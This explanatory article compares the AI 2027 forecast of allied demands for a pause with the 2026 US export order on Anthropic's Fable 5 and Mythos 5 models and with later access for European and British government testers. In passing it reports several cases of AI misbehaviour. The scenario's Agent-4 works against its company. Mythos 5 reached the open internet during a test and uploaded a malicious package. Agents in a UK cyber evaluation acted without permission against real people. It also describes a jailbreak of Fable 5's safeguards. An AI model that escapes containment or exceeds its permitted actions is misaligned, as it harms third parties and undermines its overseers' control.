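# How governments respond to shared access to frontier AI models and to calls for a pause

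## The forecast that outdated access would lead allies to demand a pause

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, including those that only their developers can use. American companies, among them Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, build most of them. Chinese companies are some months behind, and almost no other country builds any. Foreign governments therefore depend on a few companies and the US government for access to the strongest models. Governments disagree about this access and about whether states should agree to halt or slow AI development. An influential 2025 forecast linked the two disputes, predicting that allies who discovered they had been looking at outdated models would turn on the United States and call for a pause.

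Few countries build frontier models because few have the chips. Anthropic called computing power the most important ingredient of AI development in *2028* (2026), a paper on the contest between the United States and China. American companies develop the most capable chips, and the US government limits China's supply of them. Europe controls about five per cent of the world's AI computing power and the United States eighty, according to *Europe 2031*, a scenario written in 2026 to warn European politicians. The ranking of countries can still change. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Chinese and Japanese models had come closer to the strongest American ones faster than intelligence agencies expected.

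### Internal deployment and the forms of access

A company can use a model internally (internal deployment) long before it releases the model to outsiders (external deployment), so release dates understate how far ahead a developer is. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, a month after OpenAI released the comparable o1. But OpenAI had probably worked on o1 for many months, so it probably had a model as good as R1 well before it released o1.

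The forecast is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published on 3 April 2025. *AI 2027* treats internal deployment as a concern because a company's most valuable use of a strong model is to help build the next one. It measures this help with a multiplier, the speed of algorithmic research with AI divided by its speed without. At a multiplier of 1.5, a week of research yields what a week and a half would without AI. By June 2027 in the scenario, the multiplier is 10, so a government that sees a model three months late is thirty months of ordinary algorithmic research behind. Its overall lag is closer to fifteen months, because the scenario attributes about half of all progress to added computing power, which does not speed up. As the multiplier rises, the same delay in access leaves a government further behind each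 month.

What a government learns in the meantime depends on the kind of access it has. The most common kind is the public product, which may be weaker than the model the developer keeps for itself. In *AI 2027*, for example, the company sells Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker version of its internal Agent-3. An API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's servers, allows heavier use, but the developer sets the limits and can end the service. An isolated copy runs apart from the developer's other systems, which suits secret work, but it stays at the version first installed until somebody updates it.

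Evaluator access is permission for a government body or an independent tester to examine a model, sometimes with its safeguards removed. It can reveal things no customer would see. In the scenario, a week before Agent-3-mini is released, an outside evaluator retrains it on public data about biological weapons and finds that it gives amateurs alarmingly good instructions. The released version, however, resists nearly all attempts at misuse.

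The fullest access is possession of the weights, the trained parameters that make up the model. Anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run and alter the model without the developer's consent. In the scenario, China steals the weights of Agent-2 but still works at only half the American pace, mainly because it lacks chips.

### From Britain's exclusion to the summits

*AI 2027* has had millions of readers, including US Vice President Vance, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. It draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and is meant as a forecast, not a recommendation. It gives 2027 as the single most likely year for the arrival of AI that matches humans generally, though the median estimates behind it were somewhat later. By its own account, the forecast is less well supported after 2026, when all the diplomacy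 discussed here takes place.

In January 2027, OpenBrain, the story's fictional leading American company, decides to keep Agent-2 in house. It cites the model's dangers and wants to use it for research. Only the team, the company's leaders and security staff, a few dozen US officials, and Chinese spies know the model's full abilities, so the Chinese government learns of it before the British government does.

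By May OpenBrain has Agent-3, and America's allies are still "out of the loop". OpenBrain had agreed to share models with Britain's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, before deployment, but it takes "deployment" to mean external deployment only. On that reading, it can withhold Agent-3 without breaking its promise, because it has no plan to release the model. According to a footnote, the European Union is behind too, because OpenBrain has not deployed its best models there. This step needs the fewest assumptions of any in the forecast, because one loosely drafted term is enough to keep allies behind, without any hostility towards them or decision to deceive them. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI rules that runs to June 2026, found that countries and US states still disagree on key definitions.

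In July OpenBrain announces that it has achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the general abilities of a human, and puts Agent-3-mini on sale. In August the White House gives the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, "useful information" and limited API access to some isolated copies of Agent-3. It does this to gain goodwill in case of a geopolitical conflict, not to have the model tested for safety. Agent-3 dates from March, so the allies get access about five months late. They have something close to the frontier for perhaps a month before OpenBrain has Agent-4 in September, with which it makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress in a week.

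In the *AI 2027* scenario, OpenBrain's safety researchers gather evidence that Agent-4 is working against the company, and in October a whistleblower passes their memo to the *New York Times*. The allies are outraged to learn from the coverage that officials had placated them with "glimpses of obsolete models". European leaders accuse the United States of "creating rogue AGI" and hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join in.

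The scenario covers this episode in only two sentences and leaves gaps. The only foreign governments shown receiving private glimpses are those in the Five Eyes, and Britain is the only European state among them. Yet "European leaders" call the summits, and as far as the story shows, most of them had seen only the public product. The cause of the summits is also unclear, because the allies learn on the same day that their access was outdated and that the newest American model may be out of control. Either discovery could lead to the summits, but the second seems a better reason to ask for a pause, since a government that objected only to receiving an old model would more naturally ask for the new one.

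Kokotajlo and colleagues also do not explain why every country involved joins the call for a pause. Russia has tried and failed to steal Agent-2 and has no notable AGI project of its own, so it would lose little from a halt. They give no motive for India or Israel. The closest thing to an explanation is a general principle that the AI Futures Project draws from the story, which is that the leading country will by default gain a decisive military and technological advantage, and that this prompts others to push for an international agreement. The principle would apply to any country that is not in the lead, but it does not explain why India and Israel join while, for instance, Japan and Brazil do not.

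### Why China wants a treaty and Washington prefers its lead

China's motive for seeking a pause is the best argued in the forecast. In August 2027, American companies hold 70% of the world's AI computing power, including OpenBrain's 20%, while China holds 10%. China is two months behind, and its models speed up research tenfold, compared with twenty-five-fold for OpenBrain's, so the gap tends to widen. New export restrictions keep China from buying the computing power it needs to catch up. Its leaders also discuss stealing the next set of weights and moving against Taiwan, which makes most American AI chips. A treaty would be less drastic than either. Kokotajlo and colleagues conclude that China has "a natural interest" in arms control, but in their scenario its overtures to American diplomats lead nowhere.

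A few American officials ask whether the United States and China could halt research if someone found evidence of AIs going rogue, and how anyone would monitor the halt. They note that large data centres are hard to hide and that nuclear treaties offer a starting point. But the administration believes that it must keep developing stronger AI or lose catastrophically to China, and it views treaties less favourably than attempts to extend its lead. Its contingency plans include seizing the data centres of trailing American companies for OpenBrain and attacking Chinese ones.

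The story then divides into two endings, and China asks for a deal in both. In the first, OpenBrain keeps racing. By November China is three months behind, and its leader fears that the US will attempt regime change and that the AIs may be untrustworthy. He offers "unprecedented concessions" for a pause treaty, and most Americans favour talks. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" and he agrees with them. In the second ending, OpenBrain withdraws Agent-4 and loses its lead, leaving the two countries level. China still wants a mutual slowdown, because OpenBrain now has five times as much computing power and will pull ahead again. Talks stall because neither side wants to appear to give in, and neither trusts the monitoring to detect cheating.

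In the ending where the slowdown happens, Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute the decision to public pressure and to the decision-makers' own fear of the model. The allies' summits play no visible part in it. By February 2028 in that ending, some European leaders are calling for an independent AI effort and Russia hints at "strategic countermeasures", but the demand for a pause no longer appears.

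### Four claims to compare with events

The forecast breaks down into four claims, which can hold or fail separately:

1. Allies receive older or limited models. This needs only that companies work well ahead of release and that Washington treats access as a favour. Semafor's *Token diplomacy* describes an American policy of much that kind, which favours sharing AI with those the administration deems trusted allies and partners.
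2. Discovery of the gap causes anger. Here the allies have to be surprised. A government that already knows it gets last season's model may be resentful, but it has had time to make plans.
3. Anger becomes a demand for a pause. Of the four this has the thinnest support in the scenario, for the reasons above.
4. Rivals and non-aligned states join the demand. The case is strong for China, plausible for Russia and missing for India and Israel.

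Governments that resent poor access could respond in ways other than demanding a pause. In the scenario *Europe 2031*, the United States rations frontier AI by country from 2029 and puts most of Europe in the second tier. The European Union tries to force its way into the first tier with trade measures but cannot find a qualified majority for them. *Europe 2031* recommends that Europe gain bargaining power by building more computing capacity on its own soil and forming a coalition with countries such as Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea that could secure access or demand safer models. The scenario's summary includes no summit calling for a pause. Governments could also buy from another supplier. After the June 2026 order that cut foreign users off from Anthropic's strongest models, the former US official Saif Khan expected much of the world to lean towards Chinese open-weight models,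 whose developers publish the weights, as Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reported.

The forecast placed the allies' revolt in October 2027, which makes it harder to compare with the disputes of 2026. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions for 2025, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, and found that quantitative progress was running at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the scenario's progression from automated coding to superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks) would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Within months, two of the scenario's authors had moved back towards earlier dates, according to FutureSearch, a forecasting firm that had thought the scenario farfetched but a year later found many of its predictions "scarily close". On either timeline, the revolt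 would come after 2026. The disputes of that year can test whether the mechanism works, but a quiet year would not by itself refute the forecast.

### Pause, slowdown and oversight

Demands for a slowdown or for oversight can be mistaken for demands for a pause. A pause, or moratorium, is an agreed halt to the development of models above some limit, either for a fixed time or until set conditions are met. A slowdown reduces the pace of development without stopping it. Oversight gives somebody the authority to inspect, approve or restrict models, and may not change the pace. How far declarations by national leaders, such as the Call for Control and the Paris Call, support the forecast depends on which of these they ask for.

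AI development can still be very fast during a slowdown. In the second ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain replaces a model that speeds up research seventyfold with a safer one that speeds it up twentyfold. In *AI 2040*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as its actual recommendation, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 under a verified deal. Thomas Larsen, one of its authors, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Despite the delay, only 8% of Americans in the plan's scenario are in paid work by the mid-2030s. *A short summary of AI 2040* describes the plan as basically an arms control deal that still advances research on aligning and controlling AI. Alongside it, the group sets out a longer halt, Plan S, which one of the plan's authors has conceded might be the better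 choice.

Oversight varies just as widely. In the first ending, OpenBrain's joint committee with the government votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Under one proposed American framework, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a federal body would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but could not block the release, and developers could go ahead if the evaluators missed a deadline. By August 2026 the Trump administration was going further in practice and regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group. A company can still use a model internally while its release is blocked, and each week of delay adds a week to the access lag abroad, though a foreign government may see the block as restraint.

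## The June 2026 order that cut foreign users off from Anthropic's strongest models

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic for eighteen days from giving foreigners access to its two newest models without a licence. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called this the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. The order is also an early test of the forecast's first three claims, because allies lost the strongest models available, knew it within hours, and had to decide what to ask Washington for.

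### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The dispute began with an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of security flaws in software. In April 2026 Anthropic gave it only to selected companies and agencies, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their own systems. Constantin (2026) reported in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that about 200 organisations, including the US government, had the preview by June.

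Foreign governments mostly had to wait. Stanciuc (2026), drawing on Politico's reporting, writes in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that at first only a few countries, including Britain, could evaluate the model. Meanwhile, American agencies were trying it out for cyber defence and espionage, and in one government test it found weaknesses in classified US systems within hours. European Union institutions publicly demanded access, which Anthropic offered in early June after weeks of negotiation, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The EU had therefore waited about two months for access even before Washington intervened. The allies in *AI 2027* learn from a newspaper that they are behind, whereas these governments already knew and had been complaining about it.

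On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 went to a small number of Glasswing partners for defensive work. Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, went on general sale. Its safeguards included classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that appear to seek help with hacking. Before the launch, American and British government testers and private firms had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), none of them found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities at once.

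Researchers at Amazon got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Their report reached the US government. Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) that administration officials said Anthropic had failed to take the concern seriously.

### What the order covered

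At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to get a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report that News Times (2026) carried. "Foreign national" covered anyone who was neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, and any organisation incorporated elsewhere. The order therefore applied to a Canadian bank and to a French engineer in California on a temporary visa. It also applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff, so it restricted internal deployment as well as sales.

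Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. It is uncertain whether Washington expected this. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* mentions reports that officials had never meant to single out Britain or Europe and wanted Anthropic to withdraw the models altogether while they assessed the danger. If so, the order was based on nationality mainly because export-control law governs what foreigners receive, not what Americans use at home.

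The handle was a weak one. Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice telling one company that it now needs a licence for a specified export. He rested it on two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations lets the department require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.
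- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

The first provision concerns particular countries, but Lutnick applied it to the whole world, which Mayer Brown described as unprecedented. On the second provision, members of Congress asked in a letter on 18 June whether the department had followed the statute's interagency and public notice process (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the department's under secretary for export controls, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the law required none (S&P Global, 2026).

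A more basic doubt is whether using a model counts as exporting it. A user receives answers to prompts, but never the weights or source code. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had concluded that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. Under the "deemed export" rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. But the rule requires a release of the technology, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites the department's 2016 statement that potential access alone is not a release.

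Commerce would most likely respond by pointing to distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek of doing this. The essay replies that people can also reconstruct source code, with much effort, from the machine-readable version of a program, yet the regulations exempt that version from the deemed-export rule. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada made a similar argument against the order in a lawsuit filed on 23 June.

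The speed of the order mattered more to foreign governments than the quality of the legal argument. In a single evening, one letter with no public notice had removed a product that was in commercial use around the world.

### Why some early users kept the preview

The shutdown was partial. Constantin, drawing on Bloomberg, reported that the industrial cybersecurity company Dragos and the network equipment maker Cisco had confirmed they still had Mythos Preview. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access.

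Constantin attributed the difference to the export rule, not to any judgement of who deserved the model. The wording of Lutnick's letter supports this, because he imposed the licence requirement on "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model" and did not name the April preview, so organisations already working with the preview could continue. Dragos and Cisco are also American, although both presumably employ foreigners, whom a broader order would have covered. ENISA was the worst placed, because it is a foreign public body and Anthropic had made its offer to the Union only days before the letter. If that offer was for Mythos 5, the order plainly barred it. If it was for the preview, Anthropic must have withdrawn it out of caution, since the wording did not require it to.

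An ally's position on 12 June thus depended on how early it had gained access. After weeks of negotiation, the EU lost its access within days, though Chatham House presumed in early July that the EU would regain it.

### Britain's request

British ministers treated the order as the loss of technology they had come to rely on. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, complained that the whole country had lost the world's best AI within a week and concluded that Britain needed AI capability of its own, City AM reported. Prime Minister Keir Starmer's office lobbied Washington to exempt British nationals and companies.

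The Telegraph first reported the lobbying and quoted an anonymous source familiar with the matter, who predicted "zero chance" of special treatment for Britain. Other outlets relied on that source and repeated the prediction with growing confidence. City AM wrote that the White House was poised to reject the request, and The Next Web said in its headline that the answer was no.

The New York Post's *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026) added separate support on 16 June. The Post credited the Telegraph with the news of the request but had its own source, a Trump administration official, who said that exempting any country, even a member of the G7 group of large Western economies and Japan, would be "completely illogical". Both newspapers relied on unnamed sources, whose accounts agreed, and neither cited a formal decision. Later events support those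 accounts. Britain received no exemption of its own, and the administration relaxed the controls on Fable 5 for the whole world at once, as officials had indicated it probably would if it relaxed them.

### The G7 at Evian

The order came three days before G7 leaders gathered at Evian-les-Bains in France. The European Union said the order showed the bloc's need for "technological sovereignty", Semafor reported as the summit opened. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, blamed "overreliance on certain models" and added that "nobody has done anything wrong in the situation" (Fortune, 2026). He said the mistake would be to accept the situation and not build out and diversify. These reactions were milder than the outrage *AI 2027* describes. A European businessman, Uljan Sharka of the AI company Domyn, even sided with Washington, telling Politico that Anthropic had forced the government to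 act by advertising how good its models were at finding flaws.

At the opening dinner on Monday 15 June, G7 leaders raised the idea of access for "trusted partners", mainly with Lutnick, according to a Reuters report in The Nightly, *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*. The partners could be countries or companies. A White House official replied only that there was an open line to allies and that the administration remained committed to dealing with the security concerns.

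President Emmanuel Macron of France led the main discussion on the Wednesday, which the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies attended. Macron planned to press for European access to the leading models and had already discussed the options with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to a diplomat cited in Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). The pitch to the companies used Washington's own reasoning. Sources told The National (2026) that anyone who wanted to stop China from catching up should set up trusted partners and exchange innovations with them.

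OpenAI's Sam Altman instead proposed an international forum to help set standards for testing models. The company's head of global affairs said afterwards that leaders and executives were "coalescing" around the idea, according to Politico's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China* (2026). Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, was wary. Most leading Western developers are American, and Mensch thought a company could make itself unassailable in other countries by owning and enforcing the standards. The forum also would not have resolved the Europeans' question about access, because a government could help write the tests and still have no access to the models.

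### Washington's reasons and the allies' reply

American officials gave several reasons for the order, and those reasons have different implications. In the letter itself, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report. Taken alone, this reason leaves room to exempt users such as British hospitals, though a spy might well gain access through a British account.

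The officials who spoke to the Post stressed safety instead. "We can't have frontier models running amok," one of them said, and the aim was to make the models safe for users everywhere. On this view an exemption is illogical, because a flaw in the safeguards is the same in London as in Ohio. But by the same reasoning it was also illogical to let Americans keep using the model, as the order, read literally, did.

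On the first night, an official told Axios, for *Scoop* (2026), that the model had to stay locked down until the US national security apparatus was hardened, perhaps within a few weeks. That is a reasonable aim for a government, but of the explanations given, it was the one allies had most cause to resent, because they would have to wait to protect their own systems while American ones were repaired.

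On Anthropic's evidence, the jailbreak that set off the order was a poor reason to withdraw Fable 5. Anthropic ran the Amazon report's tests on other models and published the results in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration of an attack. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but anyone with access to those models could check it. The company also says the Commerce Department's own testing centre agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

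The worry about Mythos 5 remains. Anthropic itself says the model finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, and it has fewer safeguards. Mayer Brown had doubts about the law but accepted that the fear of foreign intelligence services using such models had a factual basis. Kessler told Congress that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models, but did not describe the one behind the order.

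The allies replied that withholding the models left the whole West easier to attack, and that with access, G7 countries could build stronger defences against rivals such as China. Dozens of security specialists, including staff of Nvidia, Zoom and Mercedes-Benz, made a similar argument in an open letter calling for an end to the restrictions. Another complaint was that a government that cannot run a model cannot find out which of its own power grids or payment systems the model could break into, while an attacker with a comparable model can. Chatham House added that shutting out foreign safety institutes weakens the shared evidence that countries, including the United States, would need in a crisis such as an AI-enabled financial crash. As worded, the order covered even the British testers who had helped check Fable 5 before its launch.

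This seems the stronger argument when the user is a government tester or a known defender, since the danger comes mostly from other people getting access, but it is a weaker case for giving every foreign company Mythos 5.

### From the partial clearance to Ankara

The US government eased the order first for American organisations. In an interview published on 19 June, President Trump said Anthropic had "behaved very responsibly" and was not a national security threat, according to Bloomberg's *Trump Tells Axios He Doesn’t See Anthropic as US Security Threat* (2026). On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved US organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. The list had more than 100 names, many of them Fortune 500 companies, according to a Reuters source in South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos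 feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). The letter called the listed organisations "trusted partners", the phrase the Europeans had used at Evian.

At this point the order began to favour Americans in practice. For the previous two weeks, an American company that wanted Mythos 5 or Fable 5 had been no better off than a French one, unless it still had the preview. On the same day, OpenAI said it would limit its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request, with no export order needed.

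On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused harmless coding requests more often. It also promised US government evaluators earlier access to new models and their safeguards, Anthropic staff to work beside them, and computing power for their research. It made no such promises to allied governments, so the settlement gave American evaluators an advantage over foreign ones that they had not had in May.

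*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) described the outcome as a fragile truce. Glasswing was due to grow by 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, but the Commerce Department could still withdraw access, as Axios reported in *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). Kessler made the same point to Congress in July, warning that companies which ignored the voluntary testing scheme now knew the government had "tools at our disposal". Anthropic can also refuse access. In September it declined to submit its latest model to Britain's testers, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026).

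The leaders of NATO, the Western military alliance, met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, a week after the controls ended. Stanciuc wrote beforehand that the official programme would barely mention the matter, and that European governments were frustrated that Washington had shut them out and then let them back in at its own discretion. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued that NATO had to adapt because AI was changing the threats it faced, and that allies could use every capability an adversary could, provided they moved first. Moving first would be hard if the allies relied on a model that one member could withdraw overnight.

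### Requests for access, not for a halt

None of the governments that reacted publicly, or whose private requests were reported in the press, asked for a halt to AI development. Britain wanted an exemption, and France wanted a scheme for trusted partners. Canada and the European Union concluded that they should depend less on American suppliers, which in practice means more AI development. The closest thing to a halt that month was the US order itself, which stopped people from using two models but did not restrict the development of new ones.

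This counts against the forecast's third claim, but less than it might seem. The allies in *AI 2027* resent their lack of access and also fear a rogue model, while in June 2026 allies had only the grievance about access, and they asked for the model. The danger under discussion also made access more valuable, because a hospital wants a model sooner if that model might help criminals break into its computers.

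The call for a global pause that June came from Anthropic, not from its foreign customers. Chatham House judged the idea unacceptable to the Trump administration. The cut-off did not lead allied governments to take it up, and Britain was still avoiding the idea at the end of the year. In November, a Conservative member of parliament asked the Foreign Office whether it had discussed with Washington a proposal to let the US government temporarily halt the development of advanced AI on safety grounds. The minister, Chris Elmore, replied on 3 December in an answer that UK Parliament published as *USA* (2026). He described British testing before release and the prime minister's call for international guardrails, but did not mention the power to halt development.

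## Which models government testers in Europe and Britain received, and when

The governments that asked for access in June got some, but on unequal terms. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 by 10 September, more than three months after Anthropic first promised it a Mythos model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) often tests leading models before their release, sometimes with the safeguards off, but in September it did not get one that American testers had received.

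### ENISA's wait for Mythos

In the spring, no EU institution could use Mythos Preview, although the model had found vulnerabilities in systems that European banks and governments rely on. The Next Web reported that euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several member states demanded access. In May, 30 members of the European Parliament called for ENISA to get access.

At the end of May, Anthropic agreed to admit ENISA to Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Members may use Mythos only for defence, Techzine noted. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* cited a source who said the two sides still had to agree on terms for "secure access". The June order came less than two weeks later, so ENISA may have lost the promised access before it could use the model.

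The order accounts for little of the delay. It lasted eighteen days, and another ten weeks passed before a Commission spokesman confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5 (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026).

Neither side has explained those ten weeks, but security is a plausible reason. From July ENISA could have used Fable 5, which Anthropic describes as the same model with extra safeguards, so it was waiting for Mythos 5, the version that does not refuse hacking requests. Such a model is risky to host. The day before the Commission's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5 had reached the open internet during a misconfigured test and uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

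OpenAI gave ENISA access much faster than Anthropic did. ENISA had GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release on 3 September, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Newman (2026) reported in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* that ENISA had earlier received GPT-5.6-Cyber. But Astra was already public, so giving it to ENISA was a smaller concession.

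By the time ENISA was testing Mythos 5, Anthropic had replaced it with Mythos 5.1, which went to approved partners on 1 September. ENISA did not have the newer model, which Anthropic reports matches or exceeds Mythos 5 across its internal cyber tests. Neither the Commission nor Anthropic has said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA received, which makes the agency's eventual findings harder to compare with other testers' results.

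### Britain's tests before release

Britain's AISI has tested unreleased models since 2024, when it and its American counterpart jointly examined an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. In April 2026 it evaluated Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reported that the model completed the attack in three of ten attempts and was the first to complete it. The Decoder reported that a newer version of Mythos later completed all of AISI's attack simulations. Britain had tested the model itself while EU institutions were still asking for access.

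AISI also had Mythos 5 by August, when it disclosed that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted without permission against real people and organisations. AISI later published an analysis of why Mythos 5 had attempted a software supply-chain attack. The incident gives some support to developers who want strict terms before handing over a model without safeguards.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access beforehand, as the Financial Times first reported. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* called it the first time that AISI had been left out of pre-release evaluations of Anthropic's models. Comparable American organisations did get access. British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a wider protectionist shift among American AI companies, but the government did not publicly criticise Anthropic.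 A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release "only last week".

OpenAI continued to cooperate. Between 10 and 13 November, a few days before the launch of GPT-6.2 Astra, it let AISI test an early version of the model, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The test used Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to build and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had reviewed. Unlike earlier test networks, it had no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all twelve runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all eleven runs that finished but needed 42.6 hours.

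AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for these tests, so the results show what someone could do after stealing a model or defeating its safeguards. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) cautions that the results do not describe the public product. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. An ordinary customer still could not have produced this evidence, because the safeguards would have blocked much of the attack.

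| Body | Model | Date of access | Known terms | Newer release from the same company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Evaluation of cyber abilities | No stronger one |
| AISI | GPT-6 Astra | By early September | Before public release; safeguards off on Zero Energy | None |
| ENISA | GPT-6 Astra | Within about a week of 3 September | Version undisclosed | None |
| ENISA | Mythos 5 | By 10 September | Version undisclosed; the original offer covered defensive use only | Mythos 5.1, nine days earlier |
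| AISI | Mythos 5.1 | Not before release on 1 September | None agreed | None |
| AISI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 10–13 November | Before release, with cyber safeguards off | None |

### Goodwill, law and American permission

AISI depends on developers' goodwill for access to their models. It calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI "voluntary collaborations" and has separate agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. After the Mythos 5.1 episode, the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex wrote that an institute which relies on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

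Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, expects voluntary access to shrink. He argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so foreign safety institutes that depend on early access to American models could look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He called any British strategy that relies on Britain's AISI beyond the next two years "unserious". The tests of OpenAI's models in September and November suggest there has been no general withdrawal so far. American companies also benefit from the arrangement, since AISI has more overall capacity than its US counterpart, according to Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher.

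The European Union has a legal power to examine AI models, which Britain lacks. Its AI Act places special duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, and the Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. Article 92 allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or to check compliance when the developer's documents are not enough. The Next Web attributed this power to Article 55, which instead sets out what developers must do, such as test their own models and report serious incidents. The Commission can request access through an API or other technical means, including the source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

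This power has limits that matter for a case like Mythos:

- It belongs to the Commission, not to ENISA, although the Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation.
- The Act mainly covers models on the EU market. Anthropic sold Fable 5 in Europe, and Mythos 5 is the same underlying model, so the Commission would have had a good argument for access to it. The argument would have been harder for Mythos Preview, which never went on general sale.
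- The AI Office began enforcement with a team of 36 people.

The Commission had hinted at using the power. IAPP reported that in the spring its spokesman said that once enforcement began "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access". In September he credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic instead, and the Commission has not said whether the pressure made a difference. The prospect of enforcement in August may have encouraged Anthropic to settle. But OpenAI offered the EU a model in the spring, months before anyone could compel it to, so a company can have commercial or political reasons to cooperate without a legal threat.

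The June order showed that both bodies' access also depends on American permission, regardless of what the developer has promised or EU law requires. Neither has needed an American licence for these models since 30 June. British officials saw the withholding of Mythos 5.1 as Anthropic aligning itself with the Trump administration, but nobody has reported an American instruction to withhold it, and Anthropic has not given its reasons.

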